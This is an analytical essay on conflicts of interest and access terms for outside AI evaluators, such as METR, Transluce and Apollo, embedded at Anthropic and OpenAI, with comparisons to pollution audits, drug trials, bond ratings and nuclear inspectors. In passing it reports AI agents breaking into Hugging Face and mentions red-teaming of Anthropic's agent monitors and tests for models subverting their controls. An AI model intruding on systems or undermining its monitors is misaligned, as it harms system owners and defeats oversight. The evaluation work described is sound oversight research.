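One criticism, made by Gyges, is that evaluators will be lenient because they share money, friends and future employers with the companies they check. Some White House officials and AI executives suspect the same. Bak-Coleman's concern is how the relationship looks. He quotes METR's own test for a conflict of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would "have materially less trust in the assessment". He then asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, and that charities endowed by oil investors paid for the inspectors.

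The second suspicion is that the evaluators and their donors belong to a community convinced that AI may cause a catastrophe, and that they will find danger and fast progress because they expect both. Curi writes that critics have singled out individuals at METR for ties to effective altruism. The suspicion has had support in the White House for some time. In October 2025 David Sacks, then its AI adviser, accused Anthropic of stoking fear to get regulation that suited it. A White House official told Curi that companies worried about their own models have "every right, reason and ability to throttle" them. An administration with this view gives little weight to an evaluator's finding that the risk is high, whoever paid for the report.

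Bass argues that alarm about AI advertises Anthropic's products, the products enrich the donors, and the donors fund more alarm. He adds that the same funders support the Tarbell Center, which trains and places AI journalists. The Tarbell Center also publishes Transformer, which reported the origins of Coefficient Giving. Bass's argument depends on alarm raising Anthropic's value, which is possible but far from obvious, since alarm also brings demands for regulation and pauses. It also depends on the evaluators knowing or caring about the effect, and he gives no evidence that they do.

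The field is so small that evaluators have to hire people from the developers. This is the usual reply to concerns about independence, but it explains the hiring better than it justifies it, because it also means that more careful hiring can't fix the problem soon. Evaluations therefore have to rely more on disclosure and second opinions.

Defenders can also point out that no public evidence shows a donor or former employer changing a finding, although METR acknowledged in May that working relationships with companies had influenced some of its judgement calls. The lack of evidence is more reassuring if such changes would usually come to light. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that an evaluator has softened a finding for a friend or funder, and that one in five such cases would become public. If the official hears of none, that estimate should fall to about 26%. If four in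 five would become public, it should fall to about 8%. A clean record is therefore a better reason to trust evaluators who publish drafts and disclose disputes than evaluators who don't.

Published criticism is the best evidence against the first accusation. METR published critical reviews of Anthropic in May and November despite friendships and donors' interests. Both reviews pointed towards faster progress, though, so they don't answer the second accusation. METR's 2025 trial is a better answer to that one, because METR published its finding that AI slowed programmers down even though the result was unwelcome to the companies and surprising to people who expected rapid automation.

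### Influence on results and influence on questions

A donor can influence evaluation without changing any result, because choosing whom to fund can determine which questions get answered. This influence would leave different evidence than changing the results would. UK AISI's reasons for independent testing include freedom from conflicts of interest when choosing which risks to evaluate.

If funders influence results, evaluators with different funders should get different results on the same test. This could be checked with Transluce, which publishes how much it gets from each company's staff. Suppose it found bad behaviour in 12% of conversations with an Anthropic model and 20% with an OpenAI model, while a tax-funded body using the same prompts found 16% and 21%. Both would rank Anthropic's model as better behaved, but Transluce's gap would be 3 points wider, in favour of the company whose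 employees give it more money. One such difference could come from chance or from different grading. If it recurred over many models, and grew when Anthropic employees gave more, influence would be the likely explanation. Nobody has published a comparison like this, although the tests wouldn't be expensive to run on public models.

To see how evaluators and donors choose which questions to study, we can look at what they decline to do. METR describes its purpose as finding out whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents, so it focuses on software and AI research, where agents are strongest and where a loss of control might start. If AI's abilities in software grew tenfold in a year while its abilities in nursing or construction only doubled, METR could report its measurements honestly and correctly, but an official who took them as the speed of AI in general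 would plan badly for hospitals and housing. Eric Syphard, head of AI at Booz Allen, told Curi he thinks evaluations concentrate on performance and neglect things like how often models write insecure code. His firm sells evaluations, so he has an interest in this view, but the omission he describes would matter to any government department that buys software.

It is much harder to show that donors cause this focus. Barnes worked on safety before METR had any donors, and people who fear losing control of AI would probably study that risk whoever paid them. A donor that gives only to people who already share its concerns doesn't need to ask them to change their work. Open Philanthropy gave Apollo general support, which leaves the choice of projects to Apollo, but it made the grant under its programme on risks from advanced AI. This suggests that the donor chose the kind of organisation to fund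 and left the experiments to it.

The British institute is outside this donor network and has no philanthropic donors, but it too spends much of its effort studying cyber attacks, biological weapons and autonomous agents. This suggests that concern about extreme risks doesn't come from the donors alone, though the institute hired many of its senior staff from the same circle. The institute also studies people's emotional reliance on chatbots, and Transluce's mental health report shows that an evaluator can work on everyday harms while getting a large share of its money from Anthropic employees.

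Donors hold the most useful evidence but rarely publish it. Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund list the grants they make, but a list of rejected applications, with reasons and if necessary without names, would show whether they turn down good proposals to measure slower progress or ordinary harms. Evaluators could also publish the tests they considered and dropped. METR did this once, in November, when it disclosed that Anthropic had stopped its check on computing power, which outsiders could not have learned from a funding table.

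## The 2026 rules for independent and embedded evaluators

The agreement between an evaluator and a developer determines what the evaluator can tell the public about its work inside the company. In 2026, several developers made public promises about these agreements, and evaluators published the minimum terms they think the public should expect. One critic has since tested those terms against real cases.

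### How embedded evaluation became company policy

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, usually in its offices, with nearly the same access as an employee. Charnock and colleagues note that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. They date the first case in AI to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents that had broken into Hugging Face.

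Dario Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposed making employee-like access permanent. In the passage Gyges quotes, the evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished products. Amodei called this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for its competitors. On 12 September Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

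Developers also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic describes as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That promise is much looser than Amodei's or Altman's, since a company could presumably keep it by letting an outside firm test finished models.

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator on 18 September (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's share alone would average $200 million a year, 20 times what the US government spends on CAISI. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund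 them.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to six people from METR. It was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes the company, describes the terms for METR. Anthropic gave up any veto over publication. It can require METR to remove information only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

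These terms are a clear improvement on the veto Anthropic held over an earlier METR review. But for the November assessment, METR accepted a far broader redaction right, covering any non-public information. That assessment began in August, so older terms may have applied to it. Officials should rely on the terms in an evaluator's report, which can differ from those in a company's announcement.

### OpenAI's four assessors

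Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI had published four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a security flaw, because criminals could use it before the company repairs it. There is less reason to delay a finding about how fast a company's research is moving, since the company has nothing to fix and could use the time to publish its own version first.

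On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo and Transluce have published their terms in some detail, so these can be compared with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
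| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Limited to agreed areas | A few models and selected internal tests |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Can the evaluator say that redactions mattered? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the pilots therefore fall short of what Altman promised in September, although they plausibly satisfy the Accord. He notes that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the Accord but not Altman's pledge. Researchers raised similar concerns in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it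 won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz still welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily and chose credible partners.

The OpenAI pilots will give officials little information about the speed of AI progress, because all four concern alignment (whether models pursue the goals their developers intend) or safeguards. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Apollo will look for signs that models try to subvert their own controls. None of the assessors has announced a study of research acceleration like the one METR did at Anthropic.

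Two of the publication rules would also make such a study difficult. One bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A similar rule would have kept METR from publishing its headline estimate for Anthropic, which relied partly on unreleased models.

The other rule is that Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose Apollo interviewed 20 researchers and half of the answers suited OpenAI. If OpenAI attested to nine of the welcome answers and four of the unwelcome ones, the published evidence would lean nine to four in OpenAI's favor when the real split was even. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that seven answers were missing, but perhaps not whether they favored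 OpenAI.

### Who chooses the evaluators and who can end the arrangement

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose their own evaluators. OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce employees who come to its offices, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

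OpenAI pays for the computing but not for Transluce's work. Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. This is better than a public report alone because people with authority over the company will see the evidence. But the committee belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI, and no government official is entitled to a copy under the terms Transluce describes.

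The OpenAI pilots end on fixed dates, and any further round needs OpenAI's agreement. Anthropic promised ongoing access, but Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. The main thing keeping Anthropic from breaking this public promise is the embarrassment it would cause the company.

The law has begun to require outside evaluation without specifying who must do it. Charnock and colleagues cite Illinois's SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the act. They also cite the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories must ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their models. Both rules make it harder for a company to have no evaluator, but a company that disliked one auditor's report could hire a different auditor the following year and still comply with the Illinois law.

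The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on outside assessors that companies select. This is accurate for work inside a company but slightly overstated for models already on sale, which Britain's institute and CAISI test without an invitation. The federation proposes an independent body to accredit evaluators and channel money to them.

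### The evaluators' own standard

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published a standard called AEF-1, with a checklist that evaluators can publish alongside their reports. Transluce, one of OpenAI's four assessors, founded and chairs the Forum, which wrote the rules, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Bak-Coleman quotes or describes the clauses most relevant to conflicts of interest.

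- **Control (section 2.2).** The "system provider", meaning the company whose model is under evaluation, must not have exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- **Disclosure (section 2.4).** The evaluator must have clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation.
- **Equity (section 2.4, point 3).** The disclosures must cover shareholdings, including a stake that a competitor of the tested company holds in the evaluator.
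- **Simultaneous employment (section 2.4, point 5).** The checklist asks whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the system provider or a direct competitor.

Only the first of these prohibits a relationship. An evaluator can meet the other three by declaring its ties, however close they are. That is reasonable in a field where nearly everyone has some tie to a developer, but its value depends on whether the questions cover the ties that matter.

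The Forum went further in September with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people had signed it at publication, and Transluce now counts more than 200. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell as well as the more sceptical Arvind Narayanan. Staff of several evaluators that hope to do this work signed too. The letter sets out five conditions:

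1. Evaluators keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. Leading AI companies must not own or govern them, have other significant commercial business with them, or make any payment or reward depend on their findings.
2. Companies embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
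3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. Companies may redact only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and must do it within a limited time.
4. Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, including through lawsuits, and evaluators can be confident that their funding will survive such findings.
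5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The Forum published the letter on the same day that Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. In December 2025 the two companies had announced a separate business deal to bring Anthropic's Claude models to large companies, with Accenture training about 30,000 of its staff to use them. That looks like the "other significant commercial business" that the first condition forbids. Accenture would not depend on Anthropic for its income, since even $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Accenture sells help with adopting AI, which would be harder to sell if its own evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe.

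OpenAI's pilots fall short of the fifth condition, and Transluce agreed to allow redaction of "other non-public information," which is broader than the third condition permits. Even full compliance with the letter might not have changed what the public learned from METR in November, because Anthropic could have defended its redactions as protecting a critical interest in intellectual property. The letter's time limit applies to the redaction process, so the redactions themselves could be permanent.

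### Testing the standard against real cases

Bak-Coleman published his objections to AEF-1 on 3 December. People involved in the project had pointed him to the standard after his first post about the Forum, and that is the closest thing to a reply from the Forum's side. He objected to the standard's length, about 19 pages compared with about one for the conflict-of-interest policy that many medical journals follow. He also thinks the Forum ignored what other fields already know, because nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI and about a third are to its contributors' own work.

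Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps with an invented family. A brother and sister found an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluator funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a well-paid job there. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of these ties. The general duty in section 2.4 to disclose relevant conflicts surely covers some of them, but it lets the evaluator decide which ties are relevant, and a person with a conflict is badly placed to judge that.

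#### Past jobs and job offers

The checklist covers only simultaneous employment, so someone who left a developer last week, or is considering an offer from one, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman's three examples are the METR team member who had discussed a job with Anthropic; Tom Cunningham, who moved from OpenAI to METR; and Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI before co-writing Transluce's mental health report.

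METR's checklist for the November assessment recorded no simultaneous employment, but METR disclosed the job talks on the same page, so the general duty to disclose worked even though the specific question did not cover them. The general duty did not work for Cunningham, who had left OpenAI by September 2025. METR published the Frontier Risk Report about eight months later with a checklist that omits his old job.

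Scientific journals handle past jobs with a look-back period. PNAS, a leading general science journal, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. The standard disclosure form for medical journals covers 36 months. Cunningham's job at OpenAI falls well within both periods, and Hewitt's consulting almost certainly does too, since the OpenAI system card that lists him as a contributor came out in August 2024. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, left OpenAI in 2022, so under the PNAS rule METR would have had to declare that job until some time this year.

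Journal rules mostly require authors to declare their interests, and a declared interest rarely prevents publication. A similar rule for evaluators would add a few lines to each report without excluding the former developer staff on whom the field depends. A ban of the same length would do far more harm, because it would remove many of the people who know how developers train their models.

Past employment and job offers also need different rules, because an offer can influence an evaluator during the evaluation. Anyone in job talks with the company under review could stop working on the evaluation. Companies already use contractual cooling-off periods, but Charnock and colleagues list these as a way to protect a developer's secrets when evaluators leave. A cooling-off period meant to protect the public would stop evaluators from joining the company they had just assessed.

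#### Rivals' stakes

Section 2.2 covers control by the company under evaluation but does not mention its competitors. Bak-Coleman points out that OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic without breaking this clause. His real example is Goodfire, the OpenAI assessor that Anthropic invested in. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but does not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI.

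He is right about AEF-1, but the September letter largely closes this gap. It says embedded evaluators should not be "owned or governed by frontier AI companies", which covers competitors too. It is less clear whether a small shareholding counts as ownership. Goodfire's whole funding round raised $50 million, so Anthropic's investment is tiny compared with its own value, and any gain from it is unlikely to influence anyone at Anthropic.

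OpenAI may have more influence over Goodfire than Anthropic does. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He also thinks Goodfire's work at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. A takeover approach is like a job offer on a larger scale, and the AEF-1 employment question would not cover it either.

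The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a rule for writing treatment guidelines that is stricter than disclosure but less strict than a ban. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, Goodfire could contribute its tools and technical findings while an assessor with no investment from a rival wrote the conclusions.

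#### Family ties

AEF-1 appears to count shares that a spouse, partner or dependent child holds directly. That group would exclude the sister in Bak-Coleman's example, close friends and former colleagues. A relative's job can matter as much as shares, as with the Hugging Face investigator whose husband joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. The general duty would probably cover that case, but a specific question about relatives' jobs and board seats would remove the doubt.

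#### Donors' holdings

Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The control clause doesn't cover a donor who owns shares in Anthropic, because the donor is not Anthropic itself. The objection is sound, and it matters because the field relies on money from early investors such as Jaan Tallinn. Evaluators can't list shareholdings they don't know about, but they could ask their donors to disclose them. Transluce already publishes how much of its income comes from developers' employees, and the Forum could require its members to do the same for large donors who have invested in a developer.

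#### Future access

Disclosure forms can't remove an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with this problem, and Transluce's pilot shows how hard it would be to solve. The six-week pilot ends around the middle of January, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it in early 2027 with a more complete assessment, though they haven't settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing a public report about OpenAI while negotiating for deeper access to the company.

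The Forum's letter is meant to address this by protecting evaluators from retaliation. But a company can punish a critical evaluator without suing it or cutting off its money, by letting the agreement expire and saying that it has other priorities. To stop that, someone other than the company would have to decide on renewals, or a contract would have to fix the length of access before the evaluator finds anything. The second option needs no new law, and Charnock and colleagues come close to proposing it when they recommend continuous assessments on terms that both sides agree on in advance.

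### Why access is not yet evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published two weeks after the companies' promises, is about how to make sure that evaluation results are useful. The six-day investigation at OpenAI shows why this is hard. METR and Redwood Research were on site, but they could not query the model that had broken into Hugging Face or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was also so large that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

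EconoTimes quotes a similar view from Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatability is the hardest of these to achieve inside a company, because only someone with the same access can check an embedded evaluator's report, and the company decides who gets that access.

The second condition in the Forum's letter would help here. If two evaluators with different funders examined the same records separately and published their conclusions before comparing notes, an official would learn something from their agreement. OpenAI chose four organisations but gave them different tasks, so their reports will be of little use for checking each other's accuracy. Asking two of them to answer one of the questions separately would cost far less than the four pilots together.

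Charnock and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for the contracts. Most of them work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and two, Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper, also signed the Forum's letter, which helps explain the overlap between the two documents. Their central proposal is that evaluators should see whatever the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see, including infrastructure, documents and staff. If evaluators ask for more, the company should provide it or give them a specific reason for refusing.

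They also want detailed public reports at least quarterly. Companies could make only narrow redactions and couldn't use them to hide unfavourable findings. One senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and the company would publish which recommendations it planned to adopt. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or an equivalent body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and eventually to a government agency. That last step would give officials evidence the company hasn't redacted, the kind of evidence Liam Byrne's committee is now seeking from Anthropic.

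Giving evaluators the same access as a company's alignment researchers may not be enough to check claims about the speed of progress, because those researchers may not see the company's plans for future training runs or how it divides its computing power. Charnock and colleagues recommend a minimum programme that covers the monitoring of AI agents, security controls and alignment. They suggest that embedded evaluators could later check whether companies keep promises to slow down, which would require information about training plans and computing power. Their rule on refusals would already have helped METR, because Anthropic would have had to give it a reason for dropping the check on computing power.

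## What other fields learned when the inspected firm paid the inspector

Proposals for better contracts between AI companies and evaluators mostly rest on reasoning about incentives. Nobody has run an experiment comparing AI evaluators who depend on the company they assess with evaluators who don't. Economists have run a similar experiment on pollution auditors in India, and other researchers have compared thousands of drug trials and many bond ratings based on who paid for them.

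### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. On paper, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

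In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement over two years. They randomly selected about half of 473 plants and put them under four new rules.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was usually less than it cost to take the readings properly.
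3. Staff of independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the same colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants audited under the old rules. Auditors had reported 7% of those plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed that a plant complied. The new rules cut that share to about 5%.

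Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new rules. The auditors' incentives therefore explain the change better than their character does. Much of the criticism of AI evaluators concerns their friendships and past jobs, but this result suggests that who hires them, who pays them and who checks their work may matter more.

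Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. Chief executives who exaggerate or understate the pace of AI research rarely face comparable penalties, so better evaluation might inform officials without changing what companies say.

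The experiment can't show which rule had the largest effect, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the fourth rule had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the rules depend on each other. If plants still choose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency will keep getting work even if someone checks a few readings. If nobody checks the readings, a plant can pay its assigned auditor on the side.

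Random assignment and central payment could work for AI evaluators as they did in Gujarat. Repeating readings to check them would be much harder, because two teams that sample the same chimney are measuring the same thing, while two honest teams that estimate how much AI speeds up a company's research may disagree widely. Suppose each honest estimate has a typical error of 0.3, and one evaluator lowers its estimates by 0.2 to please the company. Two honest estimates would typically differ by about 0.4, so it would take around 18 paired assessments to distinguish the bias from chance. Duflo and colleagues had more than 1,100 pairs of readings from one round of checks, while METR has published one assessment of this kind.

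Repeat checks are practical for simpler claims, such as a released model's score on a benchmark. Epoch AI's test of o3 was in effect a repeat check, although nobody had assigned it and OpenAI's reward didn't depend on the result.

### Company money in drug trials

Drug companies pay for many of the trials that test their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) pooled 75 papers that compared company-funded trials of drugs and medical devices with other trials. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

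Company-funded trials were 27% more likely than independent trials to find that the product worked (95% interval 17% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent trials found that the product worked, about 64 of every 100 company-funded trials would. Cochrane rated the evidence as moderate quality for the first figure and low quality for the second. Only four papers had usable data on harmful side effects, and the interval was too wide to show a difference in either direction.

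The standard checks of a trial's quality did not explain the gap. Company-funded trials did as well as others on assigning patients and following them up, and better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). The bias probably came from choices the checks don't cover, such as which rival treatment to compare with, or from leaving trials with unwelcome results unpublished. The conclusions of company-funded trials were also 17% less likely to agree with their results than those of other trials.

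These comparisons are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, because nobody assigned the funding at random. Companies may pay for trials of products that are more likely to work. Comparing trials that all had some company money removes part of that problem. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covered 409 such trials. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of those funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both shares are probably high partly because doctors cite trials of successful treatments more often. Results favoured the sponsor in 90% of trials that published their full protocol and 84% of those that didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

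The result about quality checks matters for AI evaluators because a checklist such as AEF-1 can confirm that an evaluator followed sound procedures and declared its ties, but not that it chose the question most likely to embarrass the company. Officials can guard against conclusions that don't match the results by reading the results themselves, when the company lets the evaluator publish them.

An official can't use the medical figures to decide how much to discount an AI assessment. A drug company nearly always wants its drug to look better, while an AI developer may want its progress to look fast to investors and slow to a regulator. Medicine also has thousands of trials similar enough to compare, and most of them declare who paid. AI has only a handful of in-depth assessments, too few to detect a 27% effect.

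### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for the ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds, but only Moody's was charging the issuers.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. While investors were paying S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose to the same level as Moody's. They rose only for bonds where S&P had a greater conflict of interest, either because it could expect larger fees or because the issuer was a weaker borrower. That pattern is hard to explain by a general change in S&P's methods.

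Higher ratings are not necessarily worse, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default than agencies paid by investors. Bonsall interprets the rise in ratings that Jiang and colleagues found as a sign that the ratings had become more informative. One plausible reason is that a company tells more to an agency it has hired. METR likewise learned more about Anthropic by accepting the company's terms than an outside critic could have.

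Both effects could be real, and studies of more recent ratings again point to the conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that found one agency's internal monitoring team rated complex mortgage-era securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. In another study, the ratings of an agency that charged issuers differed more from those of an agency that charged investors when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

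Bond ratings can be checked against whether the borrower defaults, which settles arguments about them. Part of METR's work can be checked in a similar way. If Anthropic's models really are improving nearly twice as fast as before, the ones it releases over the next year should show it on Epoch AI's public index. Anthropic couldn't use trade secrecy to hide the result for long. But the scores won't show whether AI caused the improvement.

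A company that can choose its assessor can get a flattering result even if every assessor is honest. Kalkar and colleagues describe how, before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that failed to get a top rating from one agency went to another. If each agency mistakenly gave a top rating to 20% of the securities that didn't deserve one, and the agencies made their mistakes independently, a bank that took an undeserving security to three agencies would get at least one top rating 49% of the time. Laws that require an AI audit but let the company choose the auditor also allow it to try auditors until one gives a favorable result. The field is small, which limits this a little because a developer has few evaluators to try, but each evaluator also has few clients and is more anxious to keep them.

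### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Bak-Coleman says the idea of embedding evaluators in AI companies borrows from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which stations resident inspectors at power plants. The NRC posted the first 20 in 1978. Industry fees cover most of the agency's budget, but the inspectors are government employees, and plants cannot choose or remove them. The main worry has been that inspectors will lose their objectivity after years among the same colleagues.

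The agency's best-known safeguard was a limit on how long an inspector could stay at one plant. It has lengthened the limit three times.

| Period | Limit | Pressure for a longer stay |
|---|---|---|
| From 1978 | 3 years | |
| From 1981 | 5 years | High moving costs drove inspectors out |
| From the late 1990s | 7 years | Budget cuts |
| From September 2025 | 10 years | Posts were hard to fill |

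Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, told the commissioners that 39 resident inspectors, or 22%, had left the programme in a single year and that vacancies were attracting almost no applicants from within the agency. Callan put the savings from suspending compulsory moves for two years at $1.75 million. The reasons for relaxing the requirement to move were similar in 2025. Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, wrote that forcing inspectors to move at least every seven years made the posts hard to fill, and Safford (2025), in *Staff Requirements*, recorded the commission's decision to allow ten years.

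Nobody seems to have measured the limit's effect. Callan wrote that the five-year rule appeared to have helped objectivity, but he offered no comparison. At the time, resident inspectors had been at their current plant for an average of 1.4 years and senior ones for 2.1 years, so the rule could have affected only a few of them. The GAO had argued in 1983 that other measures would protect objectivity better than compulsory moves. In Gujarat, auditors were filing false reports under a three-year limit, although the plants there also chose the next auditor.

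NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* also requires resident inspectors to spend at least a week a year inspecting another site. Managers must watch each inspector at work once a year where practicable, and assess the inspector's objectivity in the annual review. The manual defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism towards the plant. That definition suits AI evaluators well, since critics accuse them of both.

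These safeguards need staff time too. In 2025, the year the commission extended the limit, the agency gave itself a red rating, the worst, on "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience" (NRC, 2026), which, judging by its name, seems to track time spent at other plants. The agency's internal watchdog, the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), also found that one set of guidance had fixed the limit at seven years while another allowed exceptions, and warned that such inconsistency could contribute to the appearance of a conflict of interest. Agency staff still concluded that they had enough safeguards to detect a loss of objectivity.

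AI has an even smaller pool of qualified people. If four developers each had six embedded evaluators, the number METR has at Anthropic, a two-year limit would require 12 new people every year. METR has only about 35 employees. A strict limit would probably be relaxed under the same pressure as the nuclear one. Sending evaluators to another developer for a week a year, or having an evaluator from another organisation visit, would be much less demanding, though companies would worry about their secrets.

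OpenAI's current pilots are too short for embedded evaluators to grow comfortable with the company, but OpenAI decides whether they return. A nuclear inspector, by contrast, can't lose the post because the plant's operator dislikes a finding.

### The climate panel's policy

Limits on stays and assignments don't help with expert panels, whose members already have interests when they join. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments, adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after an outside review criticised it for not having one. The policy covers the panel's elected leaders, its lead authors and review editors, and the professional staff who support them. They declare their interests before appointment and report changes afterwards. If a conflict can't be resolved, the person normally can't serve. The panel can make an exception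 for someone whose contribution is unique, if it can manage the conflict.

Under the conflict-of-interest policy of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a scientist who holds a strong opinion but doesn't stand to gain from it personally has no conflict. The panel deals with strong views by putting people with different perspectives on the same team. It also allows people from industry to take part, and employees of ExxonMobil and Saudi Aramco helped write its 2018 report on 1.5 degrees of warming.

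Distinguishing beliefs from financial interests would help in AI, where critics often treat a belief in catastrophic risk as if it were a financial interest. An evaluator who expects rapid progress could work with one who doubts it, while anyone with shares in a developer could step aside. The UN's AI panel had more than 2,600 applicants for 40 places, so it could apply a rule like the climate panel's without running short of experts, but evaluators who need to work inside developers don't have that option.

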